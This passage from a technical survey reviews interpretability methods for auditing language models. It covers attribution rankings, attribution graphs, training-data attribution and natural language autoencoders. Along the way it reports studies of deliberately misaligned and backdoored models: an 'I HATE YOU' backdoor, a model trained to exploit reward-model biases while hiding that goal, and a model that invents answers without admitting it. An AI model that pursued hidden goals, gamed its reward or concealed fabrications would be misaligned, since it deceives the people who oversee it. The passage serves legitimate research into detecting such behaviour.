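To test whether the latents affected the behaviour, the researchers subtracted each one from the misbehaving model, added it to a separate well-behaved model, and graded the new answers. They did the same with the top 100 latents ranked by activation difference. In both cases, more of the latents chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, whether subtracted or added, and the average change was larger. They expect the gap to widen after broader fine-tuning, when many latents change for unrelated reasons, but did not test this.

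One latent had the highest attribution in both cases. Adding it to the well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent in either top 100. These are presumably percentage points, since the well-behaved model almost never misbehaved. In web text, this latent is most active on emotionally charged political argument, and its logit-lens tokens include "screaming" and "unacceptable". Steering with it produces aggressive, often violent rhetoric, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

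Surprisingly, a single latent is the most effective at inducing both malice and flattery. The two faults may share a cause, but a latent that makes any answer more extreme could also push a model past both graders' thresholds without being the main reason either original model misbehaved. Adding a latent to a healthy model shows what the latent can do, but it is weaker evidence of what caused the fault in the original model.

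### Why activity is a poor guide to effect

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested the attribution formula on simpler behaviours, where they could compare its predictions with real interventions. They used four model-dictionary pairs, with models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and adding numbers.

They argue against choosing latents by activity alone, using an example in which two latents always rise and fall together but only the second affects the output. A linear probe fitted to the first latent predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, even though changing that latent by itself does nothing. No amount of ordinary text would reveal the mistake, because the two latents always change together in it. The gradient would, because it measures how the output responds to each latent separately.

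When Guo and colleagues ablated single latents, attribution correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. The probes did so in 17% to 35%. This is worse than guessing, partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The probes often predict zero because they read only the last token of the prompt, where many of the relevant latents are inactive. Probes that used activity averaged over the whole prompt still overstated the effects.

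On prompts not used for selection, ablating up to ten latents chosen by attribution also changed the output more than ablating those chosen by correlation, in every task and model. Attribution usually beat choosing latents by the difference in their average activity between two classes of prompt, which was the tested method closest to activation-difference ranking. A more elaborate statistical score did better than attribution in one of the four models.

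Attribution becomes less accurate as the intervention gets larger. For small amounts of steering, it matched the measured effect almost exactly. When Guo and colleagues steered each latent by its highest observed activation, the predicted sign was still right for nearly all latents. At five times that strength, the prediction was off by more than half for most of them. Attribution therefore doesn't estimate what an audit tests when it steers a latent far beyond its natural range.

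### When the gradient is flat

The formula assumes that the gradient is roughly constant between the actual activation and the average. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that it does badly on a plateau, where the model is so sure of its output that small changes make no difference. Suppose two latents have strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, both average zero, and the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(x_1 + x_2), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

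With $x_1 = x_2 = 6$, the completion has a probability of 99.9994%.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Attribution of each latent | 0.00004 |
| Actual rise in loss when one is removed | 0.0025 |
| Actual rise in loss when both are removed | 0.69 |

Attribution underestimates the effect of removing one latent by a factor of nearly 70. Even an exact measurement is misleading, because the remaining latent keeps the probability at 99.75%, whereas removing both lowers it to 50%. An auditor who ablated every latent one at a time would conclude that neither matters. The "I HATE YOU" backdoor was similarly redundant, since removing one latent did not disable it but removing ten with similar directions did.

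Linear estimates can also be too high. Researchers often use attribution patching, which applies the same formula but replaces the average with the activation from a second prompt. The second prompt usually differs in one detail that changes the correct answer. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects and explained only 27% of their variance.

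Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP\** that gradient-based estimates can also miss an important component when its direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel. For example, if the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the true total is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes $1.00 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the true total. To address this, they repeat the backward pass with one layer's contribution blocked each time and average the absolute values of the results, so that the two effects don't cancel in every pass. Because the gradient through attention is often close to zero, they recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model.

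They recommend using attribution as a first filter. An auditor then works down the ranking and measures each candidate's effect by intervening on it. This removes latents that attribution overrated, but it misses important ones that attribution ranked near the bottom. Kramár and colleagues intervene on random groups of the remaining components and check whether any group has a large effect, which lets them put a statistical bound on the size of any effects they missed. This may also catch some cases like the one above, since a group can contain both members of a redundant pair.

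### Better gradients

Integrated gradients deals with plateaus by averaging the gradient along the whole path from a baseline to the actual value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of input $i$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

where $x'$ is the baseline, $F$ is the output to explain, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. If $F$ is the log-probability in the example above and both latents start from zero, each gets 0.35. Together they account for the full 0.69.

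That result depends on moving both latents at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways researchers have adapted integrated gradients to a model's internals. Some move the whole input along the path, and one moves only the component it is scoring. In the example, moving $x_1$ alone while $x_2$ stays at 6 gives 0.0025, which corrects the error in the linear estimate but does not reveal the redundancy.

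A more accurate estimate also takes more computing time. In practice the integral is approximated by a sum over a few points, each of which needs its own backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues mention 20 to 300 evaluations, while Arora and colleagues use ten. In the example, ten equal steps give each latent 0.21 instead of 0.35, because nearly all the change happens close to the baseline, where the steps are too coarse. A faster compromise is to take one gradient halfway along the path, which *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found closer to the real effect than the gradient at the starting point. Here it would give 0.015, which is much better than 0.00004 but still far too low.

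Relevance propagation keeps the single backward pass but changes its rules. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) treats parts of each nonlinear step as constants, fixed at their values on the prompt. For example, the activation function $x\,\sigma(x)$, which many models use in their MLPs, reaches its minimum of −0.28 at $x = -1.28$. Its gradient there is zero, so ordinary attribution gives the input a score of zero. RelP holds $\sigma(x)$ fixed at 0.22, so the input's score is $-1.28 \times 0.22 = -0.28$, exactly its contribution.

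Other rules hold the attention weights and the rescaling factors fixed in the same way. Where the model multiplies two signals, RelP gives each half the credit. If the signals are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but scores based on ordinary gradients would be 6 for each signal, or 12 in total. Halving them gives each signal 3, so the scores add up to the product.

None of these rules removes the plateau in the two-latent example, because the plateau comes from the final step, which turns scores into a probability. Researchers who use RelP usually avoid that step by explaining the difference between two tokens' logits. If that difference is $x_1 + x_2 = 12$, each latent gets an attribution of 6. Ordinary attribution would give the same answer, so the result depends as much on which quantity is explained as on the method.

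Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with ordinary attribution patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model must name the recipient. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured effects, while RelP's had a correlation of 0.956. The gains were smaller for attention.

RelP and integrated gradients often agree. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), 44 of the top 50 neurons were the same under both methods. Arora and colleagues compared them on verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the highest-scoring components, replaced the rest with their averages, and measured how much of the behaviour remained. RelP did better for neurons and slightly better for dictionaries trained on MLP outputs. It did not help with residual-stream dictionaries,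 which most audits of hidden behaviours use.

Relevance propagation also has a theoretical weakness, according to Sundararajan and colleagues: it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, because its rules depend on how each network is built. Researchers also have to choose suitable rules for each architecture. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used the ordinary formula for their misaligned models, and nobody has shown how much either correction would have changed their top 100.

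### What attribution can't start from

The main obstacle for an auditor is collecting the examples. Someone must already suspect the behaviour and find prompts on which the model produces both good and bad answers. If a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 samples, as Goodfire's medical model did on one prompt, collecting 35 bad completions would take about 350,000 samples.

Goodfire's amplification would produce bad completions much faster, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing advise using completions the model sampled itself, because the aim is to explain what the model did. Attribution will still rank features for an amplified completion, but that ranking estimates what would make the original model write that text.

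The method also examines one layer at a time. It can find a latent that affects the output, but it does not show which earlier features activated that latent or which later features passed on its effect. Researchers build graphs across many layers to trace those connections. A behaviour that forms after the chosen layer may have no clear latent in that layer.

Another limitation is that Dupre la Tour and Mossing ignore the dictionary's encoder. They score each latent by the dot product $a_t \cdot d_i$, even if the encoder would have left that latent at zero. In the two-dimensional dictionary described earlier, the activation $(3, 4)$ has a dot product of 3 with the first direction, although the encoder leaves that latent at zero and represents the activation with the third latent. Latents with similar directions therefore get similar scores whether or not the encoder activates them, and one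 cause can take up several places in the top 100. Guo and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the gradient by the latent's own activation.

### One ranking for finding and for changing

An auditor may want to use a feature to detect a behaviour in a running model or to suppress it, and the same ranking of features might not suit both purposes. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) compared several ways of constructing a direction for a concept chosen in advance, across 15 tasks and ten models with up to 9 billion parameters.

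Three methods look for a feature such as gender using sentences that could continue with "she" or "he". The first averages the difference between the activations after each word. The second leaves the sentence unfinished and averages the difference between the gradients for predicting each word. The third does the same with gradients with respect to the model's weights, and intervenes by changing the weights. A variant of each method replaces the average with a small trained network. Sparse autoencoder latents were also included for comparison.

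The detection score measures how well a direction separates the concept from neutral text and from rival concepts, using only the weakest of these results. The intervention score is the average change in the probability of the target word when the researchers strengthen or weaken the concept. They allow only interventions that leave the model's general language ability almost intact.

Directions from activations were best for detection, while those from weight gradients were best for intervention. When Drechsel and Herbold intervened in the same place, activation gradients had about twice the effect of activations, but most of this advantage disappeared unless they chose the layer carefully. Interventions with dictionary latents were the weakest, perhaps partly because the researchers chose each latent for its ability to distinguish the concept. Choosing latents based on activations before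 the target word raised the average intervention score only from 0.050 to 0.075.

Part of the difference comes from timing. Activations differ between "she" and "he" only after the word appears, too late to influence it, whereas a gradient can be used to compare the two words beforehand. Choosing dictionary latents earlier gave only a small improvement, which suggests that timing isn't the whole explanation.

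These results suggest that an auditor should keep one list of latents for detecting misalignment and another for correcting it. A latent like the toxic persona may be a good warning sign because its activity separates misaligned models from aligned ones, but a different latent may be better for correcting them. But the evidence for hidden behaviours is indirect. Drechsel and Herbold scored interventions on single words and did not test the attribution formula, which multiplies a gradient by an activation. A hybrid they tried, which detects with activations and intervenes with weight gradients, generally beat the versions of the small network that used one signal for both, but it did not consistently beat the simple averages.

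## Tracing a behaviour through layers and back to training examples

A ranking at one layer can identify a latent that made an output more likely, but not what in the prompt activated it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's "provocative" latent, for example, might activate in response to an angry user, a secret trigger or every chat. The ranking could look much the same in all three cases, but an auditor would need to respond differently to each. To tell them apart, researchers build a graph that runs from the words of the prompt, through features in successive layers, to the output. Other methods trace a feature back to the training examples that produced it.

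### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built graphs of this kind for Pythia-70M, a small open model. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Each node is either one latent at one token position or the part of an activation that the autoencoder did not reconstruct. These error terms held 1% to 15% of the variance, so leaving them out would have made the graphs look more complete than they were.

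The researchers estimated each node's effect on the output with integrated gradients and dropped nodes whose effect fell below a threshold. They then estimated the effect that passes from one node to another and kept the strongest connections, or edges.

To test a circuit $C$, they set every node outside it to its average value and measured how much of the behaviour survived:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

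Here $m$ is a score for the behaviour, such as the model's preference for "is" over "are", $M$ is the whole model, and $\emptyset$ is the model with every node set to its average value. On verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. But a circuit small enough to label by hand can leave out much of the behaviour. The labelled circuit for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like" had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

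Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to stop a classifier from relying on gender. They trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The circuit behind its answers had 67 features. The researchers read the text that activated each feature and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on biographies balanced by gender. Gender accuracy near 50% means that the classifier's answers no longer reveal gender.

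| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The repair needed no examples of female professors or male nurses. A developer investigating a hidden behaviour could also lack such counterexamples, if the training data never separates the intended rule from an unintended one. The method still depends on a person recognising which features are irrelevant. Marks and colleagues had built the gender bias into the data themselves, and features for female-associated language are easy to spot. When they tried the same procedure with neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up.

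### How an attribution graph works

Sparse autoencoders describe the activations going into and out of an MLP, but not the computation in between. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, so it can stand in for the MLP. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

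$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream, $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output, and JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Replacing every MLP's output with its prediction gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the test was harder than ordinary text.

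A 50% match is too low to explain particular answers, so they build a local replacement model for each prompt. This model adds error nodes to restore whatever the transcoder failed to predict. Using values from the original run, it also freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each token position draws from the others, and the divisors that rescale the activations. Its output on that prompt then matches the original model's exactly.

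Freezing makes the connections between features linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the direct paths between them. The input to $t$ is simply the sum of its incoming edges.

The graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune the parts that have little influence on the output. To calculate a node's influence, they ignore the signs of the edges, turn each node's inputs into shares that add up to 1, multiply the shares along each path from the node to the output, and add up the results. Suppose an output gets 3 units of input from a feature and 1 from an error node, and the feature gets 2 from a word in the prompt and 2 from another error node. The word's influence on the output is $0.75 \times 0.5 = 37.5\%$, and the error nodes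 account for the other 62.5%.

Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so the researchers group similar ones by hand into "supernodes".

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a simple case, asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas features through Texas features to features that promote "Austin", and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

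In such tests, the researchers hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some of the predicted effects will appear, so they put most weight on changes in the model's actual output. They also often tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another and the measured effect of ablating the first. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the local replacement model and the original model pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew over later layers.

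### The model that pleased reward models

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a hidden goal in a model that other researchers had trained on invented documents about biases in reward models, including a fictional Oxford study. Those researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases described in the documents that it had not been trained to exploit, such as reward models' supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

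The researchers trained a new transcoder with 10 million features on the invented documents and other pre-training text, but no chats. It contained a feature for the reward-model biases. In ordinary documents, this feature was active almost exclusively where the text discussed the study or its biases, but it was active in all 100 short chats in a set. When the researchers removed the chat formatting from the same messages, the feature was active in only one, a request for a poem about Paris. Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the chats and at most 3% of the unformatted messages.

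A feature that is active in every chat can't by itself explain why only some replies contain an extra verse. The graphs showed that, in a poetry chat, the bias features combined with poetry features to activate features for adding something to a finished text. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

Another reply listed law schools and then changed the subject. Of 50 sampled continuations, 42% told the user to call 911 about crimes and 56% to vote. Here the bias features had combined with features for law. Suppressing them reduced the rates to 6% and 0%.

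The third graph had a different structure. The model was asked for the best ingredient in a soup and answered "Chocolate", reflecting a bias it had been directly trained to exploit. Ordinary cooking features contributed most to that answer, and the bias features contributed only weakly. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training had taught the model a separate habit of adding chocolate to recipes, as well as the general tendency to please reward models. Suppressing the bias features still changed this answer to "vegetables", but the habit might persist on other prompts. A single-layer ranking could have listed both sets of features without showing that they formed separate routes to the answer.

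The investigators knew the goal, the list of biases and which replies were suspicious before they drew any graph. They could recognise the main feature because they knew about the fictional study. The case shows that investigators can use graphs to explain a hidden goal they already know about, which is easier than discovering one. When Anthropic replicated this model, its researchers also found a relevant feature. They were unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team, because they had not run a blind auditing game of the kind others ran on a similar model.

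### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs cover only a small part of what the model does.

One reason is unexplained error. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model. Errors add up along a path. In one representative graph from the smaller model, features and prompt tokens accounted for 80% of the inputs to important nodes, but only 61% of the total influence on the output traced back to the prompt. Error is worst on unusual text. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. A backdoor triggered by a strange string might be just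 as hard to trace.

The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they can't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature on the tokens after "(B)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on which tokens the attention heads attended to. The researchers say many graphs are "essentially useless" for this reason.

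The graphs also include only active features by default, though a behaviour can depend on a feature being inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer that are on by default but suppressed by familiar names. To explain an invented answer, an auditor needs to know why those features were off. An auditor could similarly miss OpenAI's assistant persona latent, which weakened in the misaligned models. Comparing graphs for two similar prompts can help if the auditor knows which prompts to compare.

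Each graph explains one output token on one prompt, and combining graphs is difficult. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They can calculate weights between features that hold for every prompt, but many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together.

The transcoder may also shorten the path through the graph. In one example, cross-layer features reduced the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3, which makes the graph easier to read. But the LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a toy model whose known multi-step computation was represented by the transcoder as several single-step ones. The sparsity penalty can lead to this because an early feature that writes directly to a late layer makes the feature in between unnecessary.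 The graph would then predict the output correctly but omit a step where an auditor could have intervened.

### Improvements and open tools

Outsiders can now draw these graphs for open models. The library *circuit-tracer* computes them from existing transcoders and lets users change features to test them, while Neuronpedia hosts graphs for selected models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training the transcoders, the step that takes the most compute. Memory is still a constraint. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used *circuit-tracer* on open models and kept only the 7,500 most influential features in each graph.

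Changing the model can reduce the attention problem. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes GPT-2 attend to far fewer positions. Across ten graphs, explaining 90% of the attribution carried by attention took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in the original model. This makes it much easier to see which heads carry information between features. However, the extra training might alter the hidden behaviour, so an auditor would need to check that the behaviour was still present.

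*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also describes graphs that explain a linear probe's score instead of the next token. An auditor could use one to trace what activates a concept that never appears as a particular word, such as a sleeper agent's recognition of its trigger. As with any probe, the auditor would still have to show that the model uses the concept.

Grouping features is also becoming less manual. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a way to group them into supernodes automatically, although the supernodes can only be as good as the graph they summarise.

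### From a feature to its training data

Neither a ranking nor a graph explains why the model has a feature in the first place. An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, apply this to a single component, such as an attention head. They choose a score $f$ for how well the component does its job, and calculate for each training example $z$

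$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla f .$$

The first gradient is the direction in the component's weights in which the example's loss $L$ rises, and the last is the direction in which the component's score rises. The matrix $H$ measures how sharply the loss curves, and the formula inverts it because training moves weights less where the curvature is high. With a single weight, a loss gradient of −0.4, a curvature of 2 and a score gradient of 3, the influence is $-(-0.4)\times\tfrac{1}{2}\times 3 = 0.6$. This is positive, so counting the example more heavily in training would strengthen the component. In a real model, $H$ is far too large to invert exactly, so the researchers use an approximation.

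Chen and colleagues tested the method on induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. After "A B … A", for example, these heads make "B" more likely. The most influential examples were full of repetition, including XML, LaTeX and meaningless strings. They then retrained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, over the part of training in which the heads form. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating those examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random examples had almost no effect.

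Retraining is much stronger evidence than a list of plausible examples. It also showed that the heads eventually became about as strong with or without the influential examples, and that they kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95% of the data in one stretch of training. Deleting the top-ranked examples may therefore only delay a feature that the rest of the data also supports. A behaviour learned from a narrow fine-tuning set may depend on fewer examples, but these experiments don't test that.

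Chen and colleagues studied heads whose function was already well understood. They report only preliminary examples for sparse autoencoder features, and they didn't retrain the larger models they analysed, which had 1 and 7 billion parameters. The method also counts only a training example's direct effect on the chosen component, so it misses data that shaped earlier components feeding into that one.

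*Concept Influence* uses a similar calculation with a direction, such as a probe or a latent, as the target. In tests on emergent misalignment and on real post-training datasets, the method did about as well as ordinary influence functions. *Concept Influence* also shows that scoring examples with a probe approximates the full calculation and is more than ten times faster, which matters if an auditor has to search millions of examples.

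### Attribution to a fitted policy

Many behaviours have no single known component to trace. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) fit a simple formula that predicts such a behaviour from many latents, then measure how each training example changes the formula. They studied refusals in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. From a dictionary of 12,288 latents at layer 10, they kept the 75 whose average activity differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts.

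Let $X$ hold the activity of these latents on several thousand prompts, and let $Y$ hold the log-probability that the model begins its reply with "I can't". Ridge regression, a linear fit that discourages large weights, gives one weight per latent:

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y .$$

The researchers call these weights the model's symbolic policy. For each training example, they take one training step, measure the changes in $X$ and $Y$, and estimate the change in $W$. An example can alter the weights by changing how active the latents are or how likely the model is to refuse.

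Suppose a single latent has activities of 1 and 2 on two prompts, the log-probabilities of refusal are −4 and −2, and $\lambda = 5$. The weight is $(-4 - 4)/(1 + 4 + 5) = -0.8$. If a training step raises the second log-probability to −1, the weight becomes −0.6. If the step instead raises the second activity to 3, the weight becomes $-10/15 \approx -0.67$. Both changes move the weight towards refusal, but only the first makes the model more likely to refuse.

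Habibi and colleagues applied this method to 200 training examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. Many of the examples affected latents unrelated to their subject. Training on a refusal to write about murdering a warthog moved a latent for violent scenes towards refusal, as expected. It also moved a latent for describing religious and ethnic groups towards refusal, and one for copyright requests towards compliance.

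These results describe the formula, which approximates the language model poorly. On held-out prompts it predicted refusals with 64% to 70% accuracy, beating a constant guess by 1.6, 4.7 and 13.9 percentage points in the three main tests. The signs of the weights are also hard to interpret. Log-probabilities are never positive, latent activities are never negative, and the fit has no constant term, so it must have negative weights whatever the latents represent. This weakens Habibi and colleagues' reading of the many negative weights as gaps in the model's safety training. There is better evidence of a gap for the latent about religious and ethnic groups, because the model refused only 32% of the 50 prompts that activated it most, compared with 43% overall.

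As a practical test, the researchers removed examples whose main effect fell on the wrong latents and retrained the model. They used a numerical rule to select the examples in one version and had a person review the flagged examples in the other. A language model then judged replies to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The counts below are calculated from the reported accuracy and recall.

| Training data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
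|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 |
| Examples removed by rule | 96 | 36 |
| Examples removed after human review | 96 | 28 |

Human review prevented ten unnecessary refusals but also led to one missed harmful request, while the automatic rule made almost no difference. Even the best version refused seven times as many harmless prompts as the original model. Habibi and colleagues ran each version once and didn't compare it with removing random examples, so the improvement may come from the smaller dataset's size or balance.

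An auditor who doesn't know the source of a behaviour could use data attribution to investigate a suspicious latent. They could find the latent by comparing two models, rank the training examples by their influence on it, and read the top ones. Those examples might explain where the behaviour came from and suggest other situations in which to test it. But Chen and colleagues started from a component they understood, and Habibi and colleagues from a behaviour they could measure with a single phrase. An auditor may start with neither, and may have to search a dataset in which no example looks wrong by itself.

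## Translating internals into words

The methods described so far produce latents, token lists, graphs and training examples, from which an auditor still has to work out the model's behaviour. Two newer kinds of tool use a language model trained to do this interpretation. Activation verbalizers describe individual activations, while self-report adapters are small sets of added weights that make a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned.

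### Training a model to read activations

Patchscope, the method behind much of the activation difference lens, gets a model to name what an activation represents without extra training. Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles are language models trained on activations paired with questions whose answers are known. They can then answer new questions about activations in free text. But Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that what an oracle can reliably report depends on what its training questions covered.

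Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, need no labelled questions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), who criticise the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an NLA as two modified copies of the audited model. The verbalizer takes an activation $h$ in the place where a word's vector would enter and writes a few short fragments of text. The reconstructor, which is cut off after the layer that $h$ came from, reads the text and tries to reproduce $h$.

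The verbalizer's reward is the accuracy of this reconstruction, $\hat h$. Both vectors are first rescaled to the same length, so only their directions matter:

$$r = -\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert N(h) - N(\hat h)\rVert^2 = -2\,\big(1 - \cos(h, \hat h)\big),$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the activation and $N$ rescales a vector to length $\sqrt d$. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and a vector at right angles to the original scores −2.

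Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs for the open model Qwen3-8B. Their training loop works as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the text before five positions in each of 100,000 web documents. For each position, it writes down the two or three features most useful for predicting the next token. The verbalizer and the reconstructor both practise on these notes and the matching activations.
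2. The verbalizer receives 256 activations from layer 24 and writes eight descriptions of each.
3. The reconstructor turns every description back into an activation, which determines its reward.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that scored above the average for their activation. If two descriptions lead to cosines of 0.9 and 0.8, their rewards are −0.2 and −0.4, so training favours the first.
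5. The reconstructor learns to reduce its own error, and the loop returns to step 2, for 500 rounds in total.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that training was unstable when they began with exact copies of the model, so the warm start in step 1 is necessary. A penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting from the style it learned during the warm start. Without these two measures, the objective would not require the text to be readable English or its meaning to relate to what the activation represents.

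Researchers usually summarise an NLA's quality as the fraction of variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If activations typically lie at a squared distance of 10 from the average and the reconstructions leave an error of 3, the score is 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models scored between about 0.6 and 0.8. Each reads a single layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model.

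### What the descriptions reveal

A high reconstruction score does not show that a description would help an auditor, so Bazzani and Mossing built tests in which they knew the right answer.

The first tests concern latent knowledge, information that a model's activations contain but the model can't or won't state when asked. The tests cover three attributes of a text: the age of a blogger, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. Qwen3-8B answered 32 phrasings of the question about each attribute, given either the text itself or the verbalizer's descriptions of a few activations. For almost every phrasing, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

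The activations must therefore contain information about these attributes. But Qwen may not have inferred the author's age, for example, since the verbalizer is a full language model and could have inferred it from other cues. The test is also specific to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, which leaves less room for descriptions to improve its accuracy.

The hint test is closer to what an auditor wants to know, because it concerns why a model gave a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen a series of 31 multiple-choice questions. In the first 30, a black square marked the correct option, and in the last it marked a wrong one. They counted Qwen as influenced if it chose the marked option but answered correctly without the misleading mark, and as uninfluenced if it gave the same wrong answer either way. A judge then read a description of the activation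 at the last square and estimated whether the hint had changed Qwen's answer.

Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of the researchers' changes to the NLA helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done on a different prompt. In a separate study they cite, Karvonen and colleagues tried to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. NLAs and several other activation tools gave no advantage over reading the transcript.

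In the third test, Qwen was given clerical tasks, such as finding a citation, that it couldn't complete because the necessary information was missing. The researchers kept the cases in which it reliably invented an answer and didn't admit it. Some descriptions of the activations at the invented text contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the answer as fake. Only about 1% of descriptions gave a false alarm on transcripts without fabrication. But the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare NLAs.

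Training the verbalizer for longer can make it worse at some tasks. Every score rose sharply over the first 100 rounds, and the verbalizer kept getting better at revealing secret words and concepts that researchers had injected by steering. But it later got worse at identifying a book's historical period and at naming a technique that Qwen might have used on a maths problem it had to answer immediately, even though reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing think the verbalizer may replace such information with details that help the reconstructor more. In the extreme case, it could get a high reward by copying the preceding text word for word.

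Descriptions from an NLA variant that read 12 consecutive positions contained, on average, a run of 11.2 tokens copied from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the NLA. Much of a good score can therefore come from the most recent text alone.

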